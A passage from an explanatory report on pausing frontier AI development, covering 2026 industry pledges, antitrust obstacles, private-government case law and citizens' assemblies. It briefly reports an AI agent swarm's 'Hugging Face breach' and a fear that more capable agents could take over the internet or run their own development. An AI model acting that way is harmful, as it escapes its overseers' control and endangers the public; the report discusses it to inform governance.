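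| Legal requirement | A failed test that the law requires, reported to a regulator | Every developer the law covers | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach shows the weakness of voluntary pausing, which is that the developer decides whether its own promise to pause applies. OpenAI's safety policy promises to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until better controls exist. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts thought the breach might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI did deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved, and it may have judged correctly whether its policy required a pause.

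Under a pausing agreement, an independent arbitrator would settle that dispute, and a developer that broke the contract would owe a penalty. But courts in many countries are reluctant to force a company to perform a contract, so the developer could pay the penalty and keep going. A developer that expected to make $5 billion by finishing a training run would not stop to avoid a $1 billion penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and getting cloud providers to cut off computing power during a pause.

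They find the mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. All developers would face the same tests, and they would not have to exchange warnings directly. That may reduce the antitrust risk, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues can deter even beneficial cooperation. But developers may hesitate to let one auditor cost them billions of dollars.

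In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want the law to require developers to pause. This is the only version of their scheme that gives a democratically legitimate body a part in the decision. But legislation takes time, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may choose not to enforce it.

None of the versions guarantees that a pause will make the next model safer. If developers keep improving their methods on small models while the large runs are stopped, capabilities could jump when training resumes. Some safety techniques also make models more capable. Nobody has tried the scheme, and Alaga and Schuett admit that its expected benefits are plausible but not supported by evidence.

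### What developers promised in 2026

Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Alaga and Schuett had already proposed answers to all three questions, but Favaro and Clark adopted none of them. They promised research on how developers could verify one another's pauses. In their statement about joining a pause, they predicted what Anthropic would do but did not specify a trigger. The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

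In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reprints the statement, cites a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of each company's staff, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but employees, even a chief executive, cannot commit their company to a pause by signing a letter.

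The next request came from five state legislators in New York, Illinois and California. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on frontier developers to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently. The statement set no trigger, decision rule or penalty. Its signatories also had no power to authorise the framework on behalf of their states, since a letter signed by five legislators does not have the force of law.

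Nine days later Amodei published his September essay, which gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second was his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two, if well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

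His plan has three steps. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which it could do alone. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Until they reached one, the size of the American lead over China would limit how far democracies could slow down. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett were less worried about China, partly because they did not expect American developers to pause long enough to matter.

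Three rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said "the details need working through". In these replies, all three endorsed the idea without accepting any particular limit. OpenAI went further and committed to embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and Altman acknowledged that pacing would have significant costs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

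Even so, Meta signed the White House accord on 29 September, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called it "a start". Zuckerberg could sign because the accord doesn't require companies to slow down.

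In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. It hoped to formalise this over time.

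| Text | What its backers committed themselves to | What they proposed or requested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, June | Research on verifying a pause | A joint pause, if developers can verify it |
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | US support for building tools to pace AI |
| Bores and colleagues, September | Nothing | A framework that developers negotiate |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Industry and global coordination |
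| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls, auditing and board oversight | Possible later laws |
| Amodei, November | First voluntary steps, not yet formalised | Federal legislation |

Most of the firm commitments in the table let outsiders check what a developer is doing. This is useful because an agreement to pause will last only if its members can check on one another. But when an evaluator reports that one developer's model has failed a test, the other developers do not have to stop, as they would under the third step of coordinated pausing. Amodei came close to this idea when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, but he was arguing for more careful development, not a joint halt.

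### A pledge for researchers

Researchers could also stop without their employers' agreement. A May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, describes a pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees of every frontier developer sign. Signers could take leave, refuse such work or move to safety research. The proposed list of developers has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

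The proposal was inspired partly by biologists who had voluntarily stopped work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The pledge had not been launched, and its author wanted to survey researchers first to see whether any version would attract them.

Suppose *N* is 100. If six companies have 500 signers each and the seventh has 99, then 3,099 people have made the promise and none of them has to stop. One more signature at the seventh company would start the walkout, so the staff of each company have something like a veto. Judging by the July statement, this could prevent the walkout, because xAI was missing from that statement and signing it was a much smaller commitment than walking out of a job.

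The pledge's threshold *N* serves a different purpose from the threshold in a vote. If three of the panel's five members vote for a halt, the developer has to stop even if its nominee votes against it, so a higher threshold protects people who might be outvoted. When the pledge reaches its threshold, only the signers stop, and colleagues who never signed can keep training the model. A higher *N* protects the signers from risking their careers on a walkout too small to slow anything.

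The pledge is easy to justify because nobody needs authority over anyone else, so the procedural regress does not arise. A researcher may still have a contract to work, and her employer could dismiss her for breaking it. If she were on an H-1B, a common American work visa, she would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The organisers would keep names secret until the pledge was triggered and publish only a tally for each unnamed company.

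A signer could also revoke the pledge if her circumstances changed. At a company with exactly 100 signers, one withdrawal would call off the walkout at every company. Companies may also need their researchers less as AI takes over more of the work. The author agreed with a commenter that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

### Whether the industry should pace itself

Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks good intentions will give way to commercial ones. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers around them do, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, while the money to pay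 them equally will probably come from people invested in the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it until both collapsed.

The usual reply is that the law is too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Bores and colleagues make the same point with more authority, since each had led the passage of a state AI law. They still ask developers to act first, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can respond, and they describe the framework as an addition to legislation, not a substitute for it.

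Government slowness is a better excuse in some cases than in others. Congress may need years to pass a law, but the Trump administration restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI within about two months in mid-2026, although with few published rules. Karpf also cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. The government has some means of acting quickly, and the main thing missing is a considered procedure for deciding when to stop a model and when to let it resume.

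Whether voluntary agreements lead to binding rules depends on how the companies respond when a rule is proposed. Alaga and Schuett see voluntary pausing as a step toward something stricter, and New York's banks did supervise one another before there was legislation. But an early agreement can also persuade legislators that the problem is under control. Berkowitz suggested that public commitments to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise treat their proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture. Karpf fears almost the reverse, that the companies will pace themselves and keep the government out.

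Karpf's charge that Amodei supports only rules that suit his company is more convincing about evaluators than about all of Amodei's proposals. A law requiring every company to admit evaluators would change little for Anthropic, which already admits them. A limit on how fast AI can build its own successors could restrict Anthropic a great deal, because its own model writes most of its code. Amodei weakened the charge by asking for that limit in law, though much would depend on where the limit was set and who enforced it.

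In the meantime, developers could make a voluntary arrangement harder to abandon by paying evaluators through a fund the developers do not control, giving evaluators a contractual right to publish their findings, and agreeing that no member may leave during a pause. A developer that accepted these terms would give up some control. If it can revoke evaluators' access whenever it likes, they remain dependent on the company they are checking.

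### What consent can authorise

Like the White House accord, an agreement to pause gives its members no right to command a company that has not joined. If the members persuaded a cloud provider to cut off a non-member's computing power, the non-member could fairly object that it never agreed to the rules it was punished under.

Outsiders who hoped to use the next model have a weaker complaint. A user cannot demand that Anthropic train another model, just as a patient cannot normally demand that a particular company develop a treatment. But people can turn to competitors when one company declines, unless every company able to do the work has agreed to stop. The agreement gives its members a power over outsiders that none had alone, which is one reason agreements between competitors are legally suspect. The concern is greater if members also withdraw models already in use, as the second and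 third steps of coordinated pausing require, because customers may have built businesses on them.

Of the decisions made under a pausing agreement, the decision to resume work is the one that the developers' consent does least to justify. The signatories decide together when a model is safe enough to resume work, but if they are wrong, much of the harm will fall on people who never signed. Those people may still be safer than they would be without an agreement, since the developers would not have paused at all. But even a unanimous vote gives a group of companies no more right than a single company has to decide how much danger outsiders should accept.

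Developers could deal with this by keeping the power to start a pause and giving a public body the power to end it. Their contract could allow work to resume only when a regulator certifies that the fault is gone, if the law lets the regulator do so. Companies would probably resist, because controlling the restart makes a pause tolerable to them. They might accept a pause that lapses if the regulator fails to decide within a fixed time, but then work would resume by default if the regulator had too few staff to meet the deadline.

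## Whether competitors' votes can bind one another in law

Suppose five American developers vote on whether to stop training for three months, with a regulator to certify when they may resume. Four vote to stop and the fifth refuses. The vote may not bind even the four that supported it. Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, is strict about agreements between rivals to sell less, and courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break it. If the agreement is unlawful, a developer that voted for the pause could continue training and refuse to pay any penalty it had promised.

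### Conduct condemned outright and conduct weighed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any commercial contract restrains trade a little, since a baker who promises a loaf to one customer can't sell it to another. Since 1911, the US Supreme Court has therefore read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints.

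Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*. Competitors may not fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and courts will not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped as much. Which test applies often decides the case. It also affects the risk to executives, because the Justice Department generally reserves criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison, for conduct that is illegal *per se*.

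Developers that agree to delay better models restrict supply, much as bakers do when they raise the price of bread by agreeing to bake fewer loaves. Customers have to wait or keep paying for the older product. In 1969 the US government brought an antitrust suit against the main American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. A pause would also be an agreement among competitors to slow innovation, although it would delay a technology that might endanger the public, whereas pollution controls would have protected it.

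Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court would treat a joint pause as illegal *per se* if it saw the pause as a limit on output. His longer 2025 paper mentions two situations in which courts may weigh the effects of such a limit instead. The first is when judges have little experience of the arrangement. The second is when competitors could not offer their product without some agreement, as sports teams need common rules before they can play. AI developers can sell their models without any such agreement, so they would do better to rely on the court's inexperience. No American court has yet ruled on an agreement to pause AI development.

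### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

The legal risk varies between the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A developer that pauses on its own after a failed test runs little risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to suggest that the companies had agreed to it.

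A contract between developers carries the most risk, since they would be promising one another to limit supply. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. Separate dealings can also amount to a conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to insist on minimum ticket prices, and each letter named all eight. The distributors complied, and the Court found a conspiracy without any proof that they had spoken to one another. Developers that each hired the auditor knowing that the others had accepted the same terms would be in a similar position. A court might still weigh the arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition if the auditor were independent and used fixed, objective tests.

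If a statute ordered developers to stop, the problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

Felstead mainly argues that a pause needs features that would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. He names four, and the table adds how each might count on both sides.

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Developers are more likely to stop if their rivals have promised to | It shows that they did not decide independently |
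| Duty to report failed tests | The others have to know when to stop | It shows rivals exchanging information about unreleased products |
| Verification | Each developer fears that the others will cheat | It shows that each knew the terms and expected the rest to keep them |
| Penalties | A developer may gain by continuing alone | They show that the developers gave up their freedom to compete |

In a passage of its charter that Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to assist the project, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

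Developers must therefore choose between a pause that is legally safe but easy to abandon and one that might last but would expose them to prosecution. The legal risk is lower if the court applies the rule of reason, because proving that an agreement exists does not prove that it is unreasonable. A published trigger, an outside auditor and an expiry date could then help the developers show that they had paused no more work than necessary.

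### Safety as a defence

Under the rule of reason, the developers would still need a justification that courts accept, and the Supreme Court has rejected the argument that competition would make an industry's work unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and that a court could not reopen the question for one industry. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

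The engineers' case is about as close to the developers' argument as a precedent from 1978 could be. The developers would be telling a judge that competition makes AI dangerous, just as the engineers said it made bridges dangerous. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. The engineers' rule also covered every project, simple or complex, while a pause that followed a failed test would cover only particular models. But these differences concern how much safety the restraint would provide, and the Court objected to restricting competition for the sake of safety at all.

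Developers might have more success arguing that a pause improves competition. If customers can't tell which models are safe, common tests could help them choose. That argument would justify agreeing on how to test a model and publishing the results, but it would less easily justify stopping a rival whose customers knew the risks and still wanted to buy.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers brought the first test of these arguments on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in a federal court in northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for the companies' chatbots and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that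 the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this will make paid subscriptions worth less.

The complaint relies on executives' public statements and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

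*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because an invitation that several rivals knowingly take up can be a conspiracy even if nobody signs anything. But the rivals' replies here accepted no particular limit, so a court may decide that they praised an idea without agreeing to a restraint. The strongest evidence may be a later statement, reported by Stan, in which OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Discussing how to test models would probably be lawful, but the plaintiffs would have a much better case if the companies were discussing release dates.

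The harm is also hard to measure. Six days after the essay, no subscriber could identify a model that a developer had withheld because of it. An injunction requires only a threat of harm, so a claim for one may be easier to sustain than a claim for damages.

### Waivers, exemptions and guidance

Amodei wrote in his essay, as Fortune quotes it, that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. The complaint cites Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk and Altman's answer as proof that they went ahead anyway.

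Both men may be right, depending on which activity they had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead expects most joint work of that kind to survive a challenge. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. An agreed limit on how fast capabilities improve is much riskier, and the companies' requests grew to include one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

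The phrase "moat-digging" expresses a suspicion that leading companies want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for stricter rules while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add one for AI to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

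Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the companies had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. A third said that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and feared that accepting safety as a justification would lead to accepting many other social goals. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel itself, so the answers are more useful for learning the arguments than for judging how widely antitrust experts hold each view.

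New guidance could come soon, because the Justice Department and the FTC are replacing their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Justice Department can also tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. But neither guidelines nor a letter would have stopped the four subscribers from suing, because the agencies can promise only that they won't bring a case themselves. State attorneys general can also sue.

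Only a statute can protect a pause from every potential antitrust plaintiff. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge joint research case by case, and companies that notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and result from a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also describes a draft bill that would exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information about the risks of frontier models, as a 2015 law does for sharing information about cybersecurity threats.

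An older statute, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, goes further. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against private as well as government antitrust suits. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. An administration that talks of developers shielding themselves from competition seems unlikely to make that finding for a pause. Because the agreements are voluntary, the statute would protect the four developers but give them no power over the fifth.

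### Private government

The four might try to force the fifth to join by asking cloud providers to refuse its business. The Fashion Originators' Guild of America did something similar in the 1930s. Its members designed original dresses, which the law then mostly allowed other manufacturers to copy. To stop the copying, they refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. Nearly 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them because the Guild had threatened them. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, fined those who broke the rules and ran its own tribunals, with appeals.

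In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the Guild's boycott. It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished people for breaking them. The Court said that even if copying had been illegal, the designers would not have been entitled to suppress it themselves. The Guild's hearings and appeals did not help its case, because the Court objected to a private body exercising that kind of power at all. A consortium of developers with an auditor, a tribunal and a cloud boycott would closely resemble the Guild.

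Widening the membership of a private body does not necessarily solve the problem. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote in a fire-safety association whose electrical code many states adopted as law. When the association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, companies that made the competing steel product recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, arguing that plastic could give off toxic fumes in a fire. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the companies' campaign was not immune from antitrust law, though it accepted that private safety standards can be lawful and useful if the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

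Congress could try to give a majority's vote the force of law, as it did for coal in 1935. When the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, the agreement bound every company in the industry's code. Companies that stayed outside the code faced a heavy tax. A similar law could count developers' computing power instead of coal. If the five had shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the largest three would together have 75 per cent and could set limits for the other two.

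The Supreme Court struck down the coal law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private companies, whose interests might be opposed to those of the rivals they were regulating, rather than to officials, who could be presumed disinterested. The Court soon abandoned the narrow view of Congress's commerce power that it also took in the case, but judges still cite the decision's objection to letting private companies regulate their rivals.

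### Votes under public supervision

Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that also depended on an industry vote. Congress had authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to require inspection and grading at tobacco auctions, but only in markets where two thirds of the growers who voted approved. The Court held that Congress, not the growers, had made the law, and that the growers' vote was a condition for it to take effect.

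Congress also rewrote the coal law in 1937, so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court found this plainly valid because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that fairly light supervision can be enough. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and remote areas. A private non-profit company projects the fund's needs each quarter. Under the FCC's rules, the projections count as approved if the FCC takes no action within fourteen days, and the challengers said that it rubber-stamped them. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advised the FCC, which could decide otherwise.

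The public body needs real power to disagree. Congress set up a private authority in 2020 to write safety rules for horse racing, and allowed the FTC to reject only rules that were inconsistent with the statute. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself.

Supervision matters under state law too. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practising dentists elected by other dentists held six of the eight seats on a state board. The board told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board could be sued under antitrust law despite being a state agency, because competitors controlled it and no disinterested official supervised it. If California created a board of developers with power to pause training, the state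 would need to have a disinterested official supervise it, or the company they stopped could sue the board's members.

### Binding the fifth developer

These cases allow two kinds of law under which a developers' vote could help to bind a company that voted against it.

Under a law modeled on *Currin*, Congress would write the pause itself, including its trigger, length and restart condition, and the pause would take effect once two thirds of developers approved. If four of five developers approved, the fifth would be obeying Congress, so the law would have a sound source of authority. But any two of the five could still block this check on themselves by opposing every pause.

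Developers could vote to propose a pause, which a regulator would approve, change or reject under standards in the statute, on the model of *Sunshine Anthracite*. This is the better design for a halt, provided that the regulator can also act when the developers propose nothing. The vote would contribute technical knowledge and perhaps some willingness to comply, but only the regulator's decision would have legal force. The regulator would need staff who could judge a proposal without relying on the companies, since four developers might propose a pause mainly because the fifth was about to overtake them. A fourteen-day deadline like the FCC's would make the process fast enough for most training runs, but if silence counted as approval, a regulator too busy to review the proposal would leave the decision to the four developers.

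### The same pause in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. EU law normally treats agreements to limit output as harmful by nature. The important difference is that even these can be exempted if the companies show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves some competition in place.

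In 1999 the European Commission exempted from EU antitrust rules an agreement under which nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers stopped producing their least efficient models. Buyers saved on electricity and everyone gained from less pollution. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A pause after a failed safety test looks more like the washing-machine agreement, though its benefits would be much harder to prove than savings on electricity. The users who lost access to a better chatbot would at least be among the people the pause protected from harm.

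European law also restricts industry boards that bind outsiders. Italy once prohibited road hauliers from charging less than minimum costs set by a body made up mainly of industry representatives. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Italy could not do this because the state had not kept enough control over the decision to ensure that the body served the public interest.

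## Independent panels, citizens' assemblies and international bodies

A board that competitors control faces legal problems under both American and European law, so the power to halt a developer might be better given to appointed citizens, members of the public chosen by lot, or governments acting together. Leaving AI developers out removes an obvious conflict of interest, but a panel of outsiders may still depend on the company that convenes it.

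### From advice to a binding decision

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence, deliberate and reach a joint view. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "Democracy Levels" for judging how much power such a process has. At the lowest level a company or regulator decides alone, and each level above that gives the public one more task. The examples in the table apply these levels to a decision to halt an AI developer.

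| Level | What the democratic process does | What this would mean for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer decides alone whether to stop |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly reports its views, and the developer interprets them |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | An assembly drafts an order that takes effect unless the developer vetoes or amends it under a procedure fixed beforehand |
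| 3 | Binds | The order takes effect, and the developer cannot veto it |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A failed test convenes the assembly, whether or not the developer wants one |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide which tests count and how the process works |

An assembly's advice becomes binding at level 3, but level 4 matters almost as much, because a developer that had promised to obey an assembly could still choose never to convene one. A company can be at different levels for different subjects, and a binding power can have a time limit, for example two years.

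Ovadya and colleagues do not think every decision belongs at the top of the scale. They warn against binding anyone to the results of a process whose participants are badly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. They think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision greatly affects outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid its effects. Decisions about dangerous training runs fit this description well.

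They place Anthropic's consultation of about 1,000 Americans at level 1. The company edited the principles the public proposed, trained a research model on them, and later used one in training a model it released. It could have reached level 2 by fixing in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and level 3 by promising to adopt them.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody designed it to represent the public, but it reaches level 4 for individual posts. Its advice on general policy reaches only level 1. A company can therefore bind itself to an outside body's rulings, but restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while stopping a training run could cost a developer billions of dollars.

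### Facebook's votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on the site's rules. The company introduced the system after users protested against new terms of service. A proposed change went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind | Result | What Facebook did |
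|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms | About 666,000 | About 60 million | 74% in favour | Adopted the terms |
| June 2012, on changes to its terms and data policy | About 343,000 | About 270 million | 87% against | Adopted the changes |
| December 2012, on ending the votes, among other changes | About 669,000 | About 300 million | 88% against | Adopted the changes and ended the votes |

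Facebook's voting system was close to level 4 on paper, since user comments could force a vote and a vote could bind the company. In practice it never rose above level 1, because Facebook overruled voters when they disagreed with it. Even the vote on whether to abolish the system was only advisory, because turnout was less than a four-hundredth of what the rule required for a binding result.

A turnout requirement can be reasonable, since without one a few hundred thousand people could have set the rules for a billion. But Facebook had written this one, and after the first vote it knew that turnout was likely to fall far short of 30 per cent. The company justified ending the system by saying that it favoured the number of comments over their quality. An assembly chosen by lot would have avoided the turnout problem, because a few hundred people can represent a large population without the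 rest having to vote.

### The Cambridge board

In 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, research that biologists had partly suspended two years earlier. Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. In July the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, and Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied.

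The city manager then appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its eight members included a doctor, a structural engineer, a former city councillor and a nun who worked as a nurse. The owner of a heating-oil business chaired it. None of the members did this kind of research. For about four months they questioned scientists on both sides, once in a mock trial, while the council extended the moratorium.

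In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under federal guidelines, with extra safeguards of its own. The council enacted these recommendations in an ordinance in February, seven months after the pause began. The ordinance set up a permanent city committee to oversee the work and banned the most hazardous class of experiments in Cambridge.

| | Facebook's votes | Anthropic's consultation | The Cambridge board |
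|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Facebook | Anthropic | The city |
| Who paid | Facebook | Anthropic | The city |
| Who chose the participants | Facebook, which admitted every active user | Anthropic, which sought a roughly representative sample | The city manager |
| Who could ignore the result | Facebook, if turnout was 30% or less | Anthropic | The elected council |

The Cambridge board could only advise, so it would rank at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, below what Facebook promised its users. It was still the better check, because the body that could overrule it was an elected council, and the universities under review could neither dismiss the board's members nor change the board's question. The scale measures how much power an authority has given up, so judging a check also requires knowing who that authority is.

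Cambridge also had most of what a halt needs. Work stopped first, the review took place during the pause, and the ordinance set conditions for restarting. But the city had asked the board only about risks to public health, so the board did not have to address harder questions about whether anyone should be altering organisms at all. Harvard had also not yet finished its laboratory, so waiting harmed it less than stopping a training run midway would harm a developer. The case is good evidence that ordinary people can master a technical dispute and reach a sensible answer in months. But because the research turned out to be much safer than many had feared, the case does not show that they would have recognised a real danger.

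### Assemblies that companies commission

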